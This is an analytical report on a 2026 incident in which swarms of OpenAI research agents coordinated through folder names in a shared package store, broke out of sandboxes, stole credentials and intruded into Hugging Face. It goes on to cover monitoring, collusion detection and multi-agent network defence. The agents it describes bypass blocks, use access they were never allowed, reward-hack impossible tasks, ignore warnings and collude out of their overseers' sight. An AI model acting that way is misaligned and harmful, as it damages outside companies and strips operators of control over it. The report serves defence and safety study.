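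The agents also kept going when they were warned but not blocked. Swarm traces reports that they ignored clear signs from Hugging Face that the data they were taking was sensitive.

### Resets that nobody explained

The resets show how the group coped with sudden losses of information, although they are not known to have been a countermeasure. There is weak evidence that agents caused some of the resets by breaking out of their sandboxes, but the investigators could not explain them all.

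A reset returned an agent's memory and sandbox to an earlier point, but anything it had posted on the board remained. In one transcript, an agent found messages it had written but did not remember. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of agents' activity after they had found the board.

Agents responded by saving copies of their notes to the board. They also tried to record when resets happened. The first agent to try never built a working system and produced only accidental entries, so it apologised to the others. Another agent took over and succeeded. The investigators counted 1,547 automated log entries of this kind by the end of July 13.

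The agents went beyond retrying by changing how they stored information and building a tool to test their theories. But they put far more effort into understanding resets than protecting their notes required, because they also hoped to use resets to reload their target programs.

### The loss of the coordinators

The group's largest loss came at about 01:30 on July 12, when many agents stopped at once, including all eleven main coordinators. The stopped agents came from at least two batches that had started at different times, so it is less likely that they all ran out of budget together, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what ended their runs.

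Message traffic fell sharply, but the attack continued. That afternoon, agents collected more credentials from Hugging Face machines in four cloud regions. At 22:59 on July 12, more than 21 hours after the coordinators had gone, agents connected the Modal customer's hacked sandbox to Hugging Face's internal network, using a key that agents had extracted at 20:18 on July 11. OpenAI does not say whether the same agent extracted and used the key, but the key would have worked either way.

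New coordinators also appeared. By July 13, CDA23, the agent that introduced signed orders, was directing much of the work on OpenAI's package store and perhaps what remained of the attack on Hugging Face.

Coordination may have slowed the agents down at this stage. By 03:06 on July 13 they had a working way to take over the package store, but they waited for a signal from another agent and didn't use it until 08:46, more than five and a half hours later. A lone agent would not have had to wait, and a defender could have used the time to close the flaw.

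### What Hugging Face's lockout achieved

Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, the company says it detected the intrusion earlier that week. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face closed the routes the attackers had used to run code, removed their foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked credentials.

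Each of these steps would have been weak alone. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two ways in, so closing only one would have left the other open. If the company had revoked the stolen passwords without fixing the flaws, agents could have used the flaws to collect new passwords.

Most of the decline in the group's activity came before the lockout, though, so the lockout cannot have caused it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an Italian summary of the company's report, the last recorded action came at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. That was nearly 37 hours after the coordinators stopped. Hugging Face's logs cover four and a half days, but most of the recorded actions fall within a single day. The logs therefore support the investigators' account of an early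 peak, independently of the message board.

The lockout probably ended the agents' remaining access. Few agents were still active on July 12 and 13, but they were taking source code and private data. Their messages show that their credentials then stopped working, and OpenAI told the investigators that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13.

On July 13, the agents moved their efforts back to OpenAI's package store. This shift began before they were locked out of Hugging Face, so it was not a response to the lockout. They had the new attack on the store ready by 03:06, about 11 hours before the last recorded action at Hugging Face.

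### What made the group resilient, and what made it fragile

The group's records were probably its greatest strength. Stolen keys, tools and instructions stayed on the board after the agents that had posted them stopped running. Agents that arrived after July 13 found the board again and adopted its practice of signing messages, although the leading agents of July 11 were gone.

The clearest case came on July 19. In a separate test, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model found a stolen key and code in the package store and used them to create administrator credentials that the store accepted. The model came from the same family as OpenAI's later model Astra but was trained differently after the initial stage. The new agents could benefit from the earlier attack even though they had a different model and different instructions, and no agent took part in both.

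However, this was not resilience against a defence, because OpenAI had not replaced the key. It did not yet know that agents had stolen it on July 13. If OpenAI had replaced it, the new agents would have inherited the instructions but not the access. They might still have saved time, since the code showed them what to look for.

Some records spread too widely for one company to remove. The scripts that agents had hidden behind shortened links were still public more than two months after the attack. According to *Swarm traces*, Hugging Face had revoked the credentials in them, so anyone who found the scripts could learn from them but not use them to log in.

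Individual agents were also easy to replace, because a new copy could quickly take over a predecessor's work. But this depended on OpenAI starting new agents, as it did on July 10 and 11. There is no sign that the agents could have replaced lost agents themselves.

It is hard to tell from July 12 how much the group depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary agents disappeared at the same time. Activity might have fallen nearly as much if the coordinators had survived. A fair test would remove eleven coordinators from one group and eleven randomly chosen agents from another, and compare how much each group slowed down.

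At least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package store was probably on the main board, so deleting the board would have destroyed most of their shared knowledge. They could still have communicated, since they had already found other ways to leave messages in the store.

The store was a more serious weakness because it carried the messages, held many of the files and gave agents a way to reach the internet. When OpenAI finally understood the situation on July 20, it disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It also blocked the test, cut the sandboxes off from the store and later removed the store from that environment.

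The agents also depended on OpenAI for the computers they ran on, so OpenAI could end their runs however they rerouted. The company reported shutting down the whole family of research models by July 23, but it then found another copy and stopped it on July 29. Hugging Face could not shut the agents down, and neither could a company attacked by agents running on a criminal's computers. Such a company could block access to its own systems but would not be able to stop the agents from trying elsewhere.

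### Adaptation or repeated attempts?

A new route soon after a block doesn't prove that a group has adapted. Suppose a defender closes one route, and each of 200 agents has a 1 per cent chance of stumbling on another without knowing about the block. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 87%

The group would look resourceful even if no agent had learned anything. Better evidence of learning would be agents giving up on the closed route, or succeeding more often as they learn about the defence. The agents' warnings and reset logs provide some evidence of learning, but the rebuilt message board doesn't, because the wipe had removed the earlier messages its founders might have learned from.

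Controlled experiments can separate the two more easily. When blocked, the agents in Irregular's tests gave up, tried again or attacked the defence itself. However, Irregular did not examine a defender that changed its methods in response.

In the social engineering test by Qi and colleagues (2026), the target caught the attacking team in all of the first four rounds but in only two of the remaining six. If the six detections had fallen at random among the ten rounds, there would have been a 1 in 14 chance that they included the first four. The team may have become better at avoiding suspicion with practice, but ten rounds are too few to be sure.

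A stronger experiment would let a simulated defender close a route at a random time. Some groups would keep their message board, others would lose its contents when the route closed, and others would never have a board. If the groups that kept their messages found new routes no faster than the others, their success would come more from repeated attempts than from shared learning. The defender should also change its methods several times, because one lucky discovery could get a group past a single change.

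### Three speeds of learning

A group of agents can learn from a defence in three ways, and each stores the lesson in a different place.

| | What holds the lesson | Typical speed | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation within a run | One agent's working memory | Seconds to days | A reset or the end of the run |
| Inheritance through stored messages | Notes, tools and stolen keys | Minutes to months | Deleting the records and replacing the keys |
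| Further training | The model itself | Probably weeks or longer | Retraining or retiring the model |

Agents adapt fastest within a run because they need only read an error message and choose a different next step. One agent, for example, turned to the package store after OpenAI's network controls refused its connection. The model itself doesn't change, so if the agent stops before sharing what it learned, the next copy has to discover it again.

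Inheritance takes longer because one agent has to write the lesson down, and another has to find it, understand it and trust it. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on the board within about half an hour of first extracting data from its servers. But the stolen key had been in the package store for six days when agents used it on July 19. A lesson can also go out of date before another agent uses it, for example if the owner of a password changes it.

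Training is the slowest way for attacking agents to adapt because it requires running many attempts, scoring them and adjusting the model. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, the teams took millions of games to develop strategies and counter-strategies. But once a habit is part of the model, every new copy starts with it, even if defenders wipe the message board the agents share.

It is uncertain how much training contributed to the July 8 agents' coordination. OpenAI believes that training made the idea of a message board more obvious to them. But the agent that founded the main board took about seven hours after creating its first folder to realise that it could use folder names as messages. It would probably have realised this sooner if training had taught it a ready-made method. Training seems more likely to have made it generally inclined to look for other agents and ask them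 for help.

Training may also have taught the model how to respond to obstacles. OpenAI found that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings during training when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Training rewarded some of the agents that found a way around the problem, so a faulty block in a training environment can teach the model a lasting, harmful habit of looking for gaps.

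## How can defenders detect and break up coordination among agents?

Two kinds of defender can act against a group of attacking agents. The operator, which runs the agents, can keep them apart and stop them. The outside target can only protect its own systems and shut the agents out. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was the operator and Hugging Face was the target, and each had evidence that the other lacked.

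| | Operator | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | Instructions, reasoning, commands and messages across all runs | Logins, requests and uploads that reach its own systems |
| Can change | Tasks, training, shared storage and the number of runs | Its own software, permissions, passwords and keys |
| Usually cannot see | Damage inside another company's network | Whether 100 requests come from one agent, 100 separate copies or a group |
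| Last resort | Ending the runs | Cutting off access |

An operator's better view of its agents helps only if the operator monitors them. OpenAI had long monitored its models' reasoning, but mainly when its staff used them for coding, and much less in research runs. The signs in July were clear. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others.

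### Keeping a group from forming

Agents need somewhere to leave each other messages, so the most direct way to stop them from forming a group is to separate their storage. An operator can give each run its own read-only copy of the software packages it may need, and wipe whatever the run writes. The operator also has to hide indirect traces, such as which packages other agents have fetched.

OpenAI had set up its shared package store partly for safety, to keep sandboxes from contacting public package sites directly. The store reduced that risk but created another. OpenAI is now isolating, restricting or replacing such services, and putting two independent layers of network limits around high-risk runs.

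Running fewer agents at once also makes them less likely to find each other. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding and using a shared channel. A group needs at least two such agents. Among 10,000 agents running at once, two or more will almost certainly find and use the channel, but among 100 the chance is about 0.5 per cent.

An operator that needs all 10,000 runs could split them into 100 batches and wipe the channel after each one. The chance that at least one batch produces a pair is then about 37 per cent. That is still high, but a pair can do much less than the ten or so agents that would otherwise meet. The benefit disappears if messages survive from one batch to the next.

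Removing unsolvable tasks would take away the obstacle that brought most of the Hugging Face agents together. OpenAI could have dropped the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved. But some of these may be solvable but very hard, and a test without its hardest tasks can't show when a model becomes able to do them. Other tasks become impossible by accident. According to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), OpenAI staff once forgot to upload a file that an agent needed.

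Operators also need to give agents an approved way to report a blocked task. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress complains that the agents bypassed their constraints instead of failing gracefully. But they had little reason to do otherwise, because admitting failure earned the same score as being caught cheating.

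Suppose a pass earns 1 point and a failure earns 0, and an agent with an impossible task thinks cheating has a 30 per cent chance of working. A reward of 0.1 points for an honest report is too small, because cheating earns 0.3 on average. If the operator also deducts k points for failed cheating, that average falls to 0.3 − 0.7k, and reporting is better once k exceeds about 0.29. A reward of 0.5 points for reporting would be too large, because an agent would do better to give up on a task it had a 40 per cent chance of solving.

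The operator would have to offer this choice in training, where scores change the model. OpenAI's August plan includes training models to be more honest about possible failures but does not list a specific way to report a blocked task.

The plan does cover messages from strangers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that new training environments will teach models to distrust instructions from other agents outside sanctioned channels. This might have helped the volunteers who gave in to recruiters. It would probably have done less to stop the attack, because most agents that joined in the busiest hour did so for reasons other than an assignment. An agent that ignores a stranger's orders may still use a password the stranger has posted, so the training should also teach agents not to use such passwords.

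Chu suggests using different model families together, because a message that misleads one may not mislead another. This is practical for a company that buys its agents, but much less practical for a developer that wants to test one particular model.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls focusing only on secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She is right that operators can't rely on containment alone, but they still need it at least until someone can confirm that training has removed those motives.

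### What the target can do

Hugging Face controlled many of the passwords and keys the agents used, although it could not see the message board or change the agents' goals. Credential hygiene means limiting who holds such credentials, what each one gives access to and how long it works.

Agents had been finding exposed Hugging Face keys for weeks before the attack. OpenAI reports that an agent used one on May 13 and that others found six on May 26, in work unrelated to the July test. The 14 keys from July were on Hugging Face's own site. A company can search its public pages for its own keys, as the agents did, and cancel any it finds. Canceling keys will break some users' programs, but leaving them active is worse.

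NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* gives related advice to companies that use agents. Over six months of testing, NVIDIA's security team repeatedly found secrets in plain text and no limits on outgoing connections. It recommends blocking outgoing connections by default and keeping secrets in a separate manager, out of the agent's reach. NVIDIA has a commercial interest because it recommends its own sandbox among others, but the advice would suit any server that processes files from strangers, such as the Hugging Face server that exposed keys to the company's live systems.

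A secrets manager offers little protection if one stolen login gives access to every secret in it. On July 19, agents inside OpenAI's systems used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a secrets manager.

Fast revocation can work because agents don't always use a key immediately. The 14 user credentials were posted nearly 19 hours before the upload that began the break-in. Agents had the key to Hugging Face's private network for almost 27 hours before they used it to connect an outside machine. Keys that expired after 12 hours would have been useless by then, even if nobody had noticed the theft. Few ordinary users would accept renewing a key twice a day, but a company can require it for its own internal systems.

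Sharing warning signs with other firms might have shortened the investigation. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after the break-in became public, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The companies made the connection on July 20.

Hugging Face also found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. If it had the address by July 17 and had shared it with OpenAI then, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents three days earlier.

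To share such evidence without spreading working keys, firms can exchange fingerprints, which are short codes, computed from the keys, that let another firm check for a match. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Why checks on single agents miss joint harm

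Chu describes an imaginary company with a help-desk agent and a billing agent. An attacker hides an instruction in the notes of an outside billing system, and the help-desk agent reads the note and saves it to memory. When the help-desk agent later passes a case to the billing agent, its summary includes the false information, which the billing agent trusts because it comes from another of the company's agents. Someone checking each agent separately would find only routine tickets for the first and routine refunds for the second. They would have to follow the whole chain to see the harm.

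In this case an outsider misleads the agents, but coordinated agents can exploit the same gap. Suppose each of 200 agents can pay refunds of up to £50 without approval. If all of them send £40 to the same account, no single payment exceeds the limit, but the company loses £8,000. A limit on the total paid to each account would catch this, while a stricter check on each agent might not.

The Hugging Face incident is a less clear example, because many of the agents' individual actions were plainly harmful. OpenAI has a system called auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Checking each agent separately might therefore have prevented much of the attack if OpenAI had switched auto-review on. Joint checks matter most for less conspicuous steps,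 such as leaving a note or asking for access to a dataset.

### Pooling weak warning signs

A sign that means little in one run can mean a lot across many. Suppose the operator looks for runs that search shared storage for no obvious reason. This happens in 5 per cent of ordinary runs and 10 per cent of coordinated ones. If p is the chance of the sign in one run, the chance of finding it in exactly k of n independent runs is

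C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Adding up these chances for every count that reaches the alarm level gives the following:

| Runs pooled | Alarm level | Coordinated cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 sign | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 10 signs | About 55% | About 3% |
| 1,000 | 75 signs | Over 99% | Under 0.1% |

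With 100 runs, the operator expects 5 signs without coordination and 10 with it, and chance often moves the count by 2 or 3. With 1,000 runs, the operator expects 50 signs without coordination and 100 with it, and chance typically moves the count by only 7 to 9, so the two ranges rarely overlap.

The calculation assumes that either every run in the pool is coordinated or none is. In July, at most about 6 per cent of the agents reached the main board. If 6 per cent of 20,000 runs, or 1,200, are coordinated, the expected number of signs rises only from 1,000 to 1,060. An alarm set at 1,060 would catch about half of such cases, with a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent. Pooling 20,000 runs is therefore hardly better than pooling 100 runs that are all coordinated. The operator would do better to pool runs that have something suspicious in common, such as those that have written to the package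 store.

The calculation also assumes that ordinary runs show the sign independently of one another, which may not be true during an outage. Suppose the operator checks 1,000 runs a day, and on 2 per cent of days the usual source of packages fails. Agents then look elsewhere for their files, so 10 per cent of ordinary runs search shared storage. On those days the alarm at 75 signs will almost certainly go off, although no agents are coordinating. The overall rate of false alarms rises from under 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Pooling 10,000 runs would not reduce this rate, because the outage affects them all.

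More generally, if ρ is the correlation between any two runs, n runs are worth about as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 1,000 runs are worth about 91, and no number of runs can be worth more than 100. The alarm at 75 signs would then go off falsely about 14 per cent of the time. Copies of one model may well be correlated even without an outage.

An operator can reduce this problem by comparing two groups of agents at the same time, one with access to the shared storage and one without. An outage should make both groups search more, while messages in the storage should affect only the group with access. Signs of coordination during an outage still matter, because coordination can also cause an outage, as happened when agents overloaded OpenAI's package store on July 4.

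Decoys can provide stronger evidence than counts. An operator could put a different false password in each run and watch where each one is used. If one run tries a password that only another run contained, the two have almost certainly exchanged information. OpenAI says it is adding tripwires based on deception, though it does not say whether they work this way.

### Watching roles instead of words

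Qi and colleagues, who built the CAESAR hacking team, propose monitoring how agents interact as well as what each message contains. They argue that a team can spread its plan over many messages, none of which looks harmful by itself. They suggest looking for four patterns:

- agents that seem unrelated keep mentioning the same protected thing
- agents that started with similar roles gradually specialise
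- their ideas about how to proceed converge
- the same file or piece of evidence turns up in different agents' messages

The last of these is the most convincing. Agents in separate tests had no innocent way to obtain the same stolen Hugging Face credential. Converging ideas are much weaker evidence of coordination when the agents are copies of one model. Specialisation is also normal in legitimate teams.

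Qi and colleagues did not test whether the patterns can be used to detect attacking teams. That would require comparing attacking teams with ordinary ones to see how often each pattern appears in harmless work. The patterns also come from a team with fixed roles and labelled files, and an improvised group may leave less tidy records.

The proposal depends on access to the agents' messages, which an outside target rarely has. Even an operator has to know where the messages are, and in July OpenAI was not watching the folder names that its agents were using as a message board. If it had been, it would have had little need to study roles, because the agents openly discussed cheating in English.

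Interaction patterns should be more useful when agents hide what they mean. Chu cites work in which agents colluded through statements that were all true and individually harmless, so a search for hidden messages would have found nothing. Detectors that use a model's internal activity also have limits. Rose and colleagues' detector ranked every collusive run above every innocent one when the kind of collusion was similar to those in its training data, but did substantially worse on unfamiliar kinds.

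Chu argues that no detector based only on behaviour can remove this kind of error, because ordinary language varies enough to carry hidden signals. Pooling more runs doesn't help if the hidden messages look exactly like ordinary ones, because any sign the operator counts will be equally common in both. But the agents still have to act on what they learn, so the operator can check whether their actions reflect knowledge they should not have.

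### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' unusual behaviour at least four times before they connected it with Hugging Face:

| Date | What staff found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board, and unauthorised internet access | Left agents able to write to the store |
| June 27 | Agents using the store to exchange messages and reach other machines | Let the test continue |
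| July 5 | An administrator-level takeover of the store | Repaired the store and restarted tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

Each of these signs was clear without being combined with others. The responders on June 27 understood what the agents were doing but misjudged what it meant. OpenAI now says that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. It plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate, and to decide in advance who can pause a test.

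A shared incident log might also have helped, because the staff on call in June could have seen that another team had noticed a message board a month earlier. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

The delay on July 19 gave the agents time to gain more access. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had stolen the credentials that let them read the 956 secrets, and by 15:59 they controlled one of the machines the package store ran on. OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37.

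### OpenAI's new monitoring and its first test

OpenAI has extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to the training and testing of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

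This rule puts the burden on whoever wants to continue. On June 27 it would have required a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. On July 19, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come before agents read the secrets.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI revised the monitoring after it knew what had happened, and it gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that flagged half of all runs would also have caught the agents.

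Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes an incident on September 20. An agent had to identify the author of a blog post, but its search tool found nothing useful. The agent discovered that a configuration mistake let some traffic out and used this to question a public chatbot. The monitor flagged the run in less than 15 minutes, and a person soon began to review it. However, the automatic stop failed, and OpenAI cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

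The monitoring therefore worked much better than the response. The episode involved a single agent, so it doesn't show how the system would handle a group. But a group can do a lot in that time, as the first hours of the main board showed.

OpenAI then paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Some of this activity may have happened before OpenAI introduced its August measures, so it is weak evidence of whether they work.

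Training resumed on October 1, after further repairs. According to Diario TI, OpenAI now trains its frontier models and runs most tests without live internet access. Agents browse a stored copy of part of the web and can communicate only with other authorised agents. The environment still has some outside connections, which OpenAI needs to run and monitor its experiments.

OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack copies of these systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the models managed, among other things, to communicate across isolated tasks. Their findings led to software repairs and tighter network limits. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That statement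 doesn't rule out agents doing so with more effort, and it covers internet access, not messages between agents.

Outside evidence is limited. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

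The most useful evidence would be how often agents try to use unauthorised channels now, compared with before July. OpenAI's August report charts the rate of such communication during one earlier training run, so the company could publish the same measure for its new runs. It would also need to show that any drop in the rate wasn't just the result of agents moving to channels it doesn't monitor.

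### What these defences cost

Strict separation prevents useful teamwork as well as harmful coordination. Several agents can be faster than one, and companies may also want to use groups of them for defence. An authorised channel preserves some of this benefit, but the operator must predict which agents will need to communicate. Agents with separate tasks would also be unable to share legitimate discoveries, such as a fix for a broken tool.

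False alarms are a bigger burden when real coordination is rare. Suppose 1 in 100 batches is coordinated and the operator uses the 100-run alarm. Out of 10,000 batches, the alarm will catch about 55 of the 100 coordinated ones and stop about 280 ordinary ones, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false. Staff who see this often may start to assume that the next alarm is false too. Fewer than 10 ordinary batches would set off the 1,000-run alarm, provided the runs were independent.

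Privacy matters most outside the laboratory, where agents working for customers may handle medical notes or private emails that a monitor would read along with their other messages. Looking for coordination between different customers' agents is harder still, because the operator has to combine records that those customers expect it to keep apart. Recording only which agents communicate, and when, would expose less, but it can still reveal, for example, that two companies are negotiating. It would also miss the plain-English messages that would have been the easiest sign to catch in July.

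## Can teams of AI agents defend a network together?

A company could use a team of AI agents to defend its network. In simulated networks, such teams do far better than no defence, but people designed most of their teamwork, and the attackers usually followed a script. These teams are largely untried in real networks. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in real use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Companies do automate some responses, but with fixed rules that isolate or wipe a machine when a known sign of attack appears.

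### What a defending team has to divide

A defending team has five jobs:

- watching the network for signs of an intruder
- diagnosing which of those signs are real
- isolating machines that the intruder has reached
- repairing them
- keeping the service running for ordinary users

The last job conflicts with the others, because nobody can use a machine while it is cut off or under repair. The order also matters. If defenders repair a machine before isolating it, the intruder may come back from a neighbouring machine. If they isolate it before diagnosing it, they may cut off a healthy server. Wiping a machine too early can also destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in.

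A team can divide the work by job or by territory. If it divides the work by territory, each agent can do all five jobs in its own part of the network and needs few handovers. But an intruder can cross from one territory to another, so the agents still need to warn their neighbours.

### Five defenders and one-byte messages

By 2024, single agents had learned to defend simulated networks, but this approach scales poorly to large ones, according to Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. That year, TTCP, a defence research partnership of five countries, ran *CAGE Challenge 4*, a competition that tested multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by reward while they act in the same environment. Each agent defended its own part of the network.

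The simulated network belongs to a fictional military base. Four of the five defenders guard one zone each, and the fifth guards all three zones of the headquarters. A contractor's network has no defender, and the attacker always keeps a foothold there, so the team can contain the attacker but never remove it. Some defenders can send one another 8-bit messages, which have only 256 possible values, so they can convey a simple warning but not the evidence behind it.

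Blocking traffic between zones takes one time step, examining a machine takes two, removing malicious programs takes three, and restoring a machine to a known good state takes five. Simulated users keep working throughout and occasionally set off false alarms.

The team starts with 0 points and loses some whenever users cannot work or the attacker does damage. In the most important zone during its mission, the team loses 10 points for each failed user task, the same as for each disruption by the attacker. If a defender restores a healthy machine there, and its user tries to work during all five steps of the restore, the team loses 50 points.

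Agents following hand-written rules won the competition. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that the best team of trained agents came fifth. That team, apparently the one other researchers call KEEP, represents the network as a graph of machines and connections, so it can handle networks of different sizes.

Learned defenders have since improved. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) introduced H-MARL, which splits a defender's job into smaller tasks. When Rice and colleagues reran KEEP and H-MARL, KEEP scored about −191 and H-MARL about −131. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593, so both systems prevented at least 97 per cent of that loss.

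### Was the cooperation learned?

In most of these systems, people decided how the agents would divide the work, and training taught each agent how to do its share.

| System | What people decided | What training decided |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | Each defender's territory | How each defender acts, learned separately |
| H-MARL | Territories and smaller tasks | How to carry out the tasks |
| Learned communication | The two defenders and their territories | How they act, and who may send information to whom |
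| Language-model teams (below) | Every role and handover | Nothing specific to the team |

*Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in the third row, comes closest to learned cooperation. It trains two defenders on a network of six machines against an attacker with a fixed plan. Training adjusts both the defenders' behaviour and a map of which defender may receive information from the other. Two defenders have only two possible one-way links, so the study provides little evidence about how a large team would learn whom to consult.

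Even when defenders learn to communicate, their messages may not be useful. Blocking the messages after training would show whether the defenders depend on them. If they do, they should also be retrained without messages, since they might have learned to manage without them.

Language models can join a team of defending agents without special training. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) puts them in charge of zones in CAGE Challenge 4, but they don't automatically follow its rules. Rice and colleagues point to an analysis of 499 explained actions from one episode. In a group of 101 of these actions, the agent was typically still setting up a decoy when it ordered another action, which the simulator would have ignored.

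### What the scores leave out

Because the simulator ignores orders to busy agents, a coordinator needs to know whether defenders are free to act as well as what they should do. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that could see which machines the attacker controlled and order defenders to restore them. When it sent orders immediately, KEEP's defenders carried out 60.5 per cent of them and H-MARL's 35.8 per cent. When it waited until a defender was free, both figures rose to about 99 per cent. Against a harsher attacker, waiting improved KEEP's score by 173 points and H-MARL's by 316.

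The simulator also deducts one point for every restoration, which the published scoring tables don't list. KEEP orders about 77 restorations per episode and H-MARL about 37, so the deduction accounts for about 40 of the 51 points by which H-MARL led when Rice and colleagues ran both on the same scenarios. Restoring fewer machines is a real advantage, and by KEEP's own criterion only 45.6 per cent of its restorations were correct. But a reader who doesn't know about the deduction might think that H-MARL is much better at stopping attackers.

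Small differences between scores mean very little. Rice and colleagues found that two runs of the same KEEP model on the same 100 scenarios could differ by 14.9 points, because the model chooses its actions partly at random, while 4.65 points separated first and second place in the competition. Training adds more variation. Three new versions of KEEP, trained with a corrected form of the same program, had average scores ranging from −317 to −190.

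The same caution applies to newer systems. *ACDZero* (2026), in which a defender runs 16 simulations before each action, uses the same test of 100 episodes against the same scripted attacker. Another recent team, HC-MARL, has a reported score of −146.2. However, Rice and colleagues note that its published action counts include about 230 restorations per episode, and the penalties for those would total more than 146.2 points. Either the score leaves out these penalties, or the scored runs used far fewer restorations.

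Changing the attacker matters much more. The harsher attacker gains control of machines faster, returns to those it already holds and spends more time disrupting services. Although it too followed a script, it increased both teams' losses about sixfold, to 1,116 points for KEEP and 843 for H-MARL. The usual score may therefore measure how well a team handles one particular opponent more than how well it defends a network.

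### Repairing a network and replaying the attack

Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, tested repairs on copies of office networks that ran real firewall, switch and router software. Their system runs an attack, lets a team of language-model agents change the network, then runs exactly the same attack again. The effectiveness of a repair is

share of attack steps that succeed before − share that succeed after

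If 8 of 10 steps succeed before the repair and 5 of 10 afterwards, the repair's effectiveness is 0.3. A repair counts as successful if its effectiveness is above zero and the compromised machine can still reach another local machine and a website.

The coordination in this team is designed. One agent suggests a repair, another writes the commands, and a critic checks them and can send them back up to four times before the last version goes ahead. Frydman and colleagues compared this team with a single agent doing all three jobs and with a team whose critic could not ask for changes. All three setups used GPT-5.4 mini and had the same access to the network. They made 1,782 repair attempts across four kinds of attack and three networks.

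| | Successful repairs | Connections preserved | Cost per attempt | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.7% | 92.0% | $0.09 | 60 seconds |
| Team without revisions | 38.6% | 94.3% | $0.22 | 96 seconds |
| Full team | 46.7% | 88.0% | $0.47 | 124 seconds |

The full team succeeded more than four times as often as the single agent, but it also cost about five times as much. For roughly the price of one attempt by the full team, a defender could buy five attempts by the single agent or two by the team without revisions. If attempts succeed independently, the chances that at least one works are

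single agent: 1 − 0.893<sup>5</sup> ≈ 43%

team without revisions: 1 − 0.614<sup>2</sup> ≈ 62%

By this rough measure, separate roles are worthwhile but the critic's revisions are not. The critic also made the team more likely to break a connection. Its revisions might still be worthwhile if testing each repair were slow or expensive, because fewer attempts would be better.

The agents were much better at changing individual machines than at controlling traffic between them. The full team succeeded in 63.3 per cent of 341 attempts to tighten a machine's settings or permissions, but in only 5.8 per cent of 139 attempts to filter traffic at network devices. The filtering rules often looked correct but were in the wrong place, or came after another rule that let the traffic through. The critic could not reliably catch these mistakes because it saw the commands but not their effect. Failing at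 filtering is a serious weakness in a defending team, since isolating an intruder often depends on it.

Replaying the same attack shows clearly whether a repair changed the result, but it makes the defenders' job easier because the agent that suggests repairs reads a report of the attack that will test them. A real attacker could also respond to a repair, for example by using a different program when the usual one stops working. Frydman and colleagues say their results don't apply to attackers who adapt, and the Hugging Face agents often changed route when blocked.

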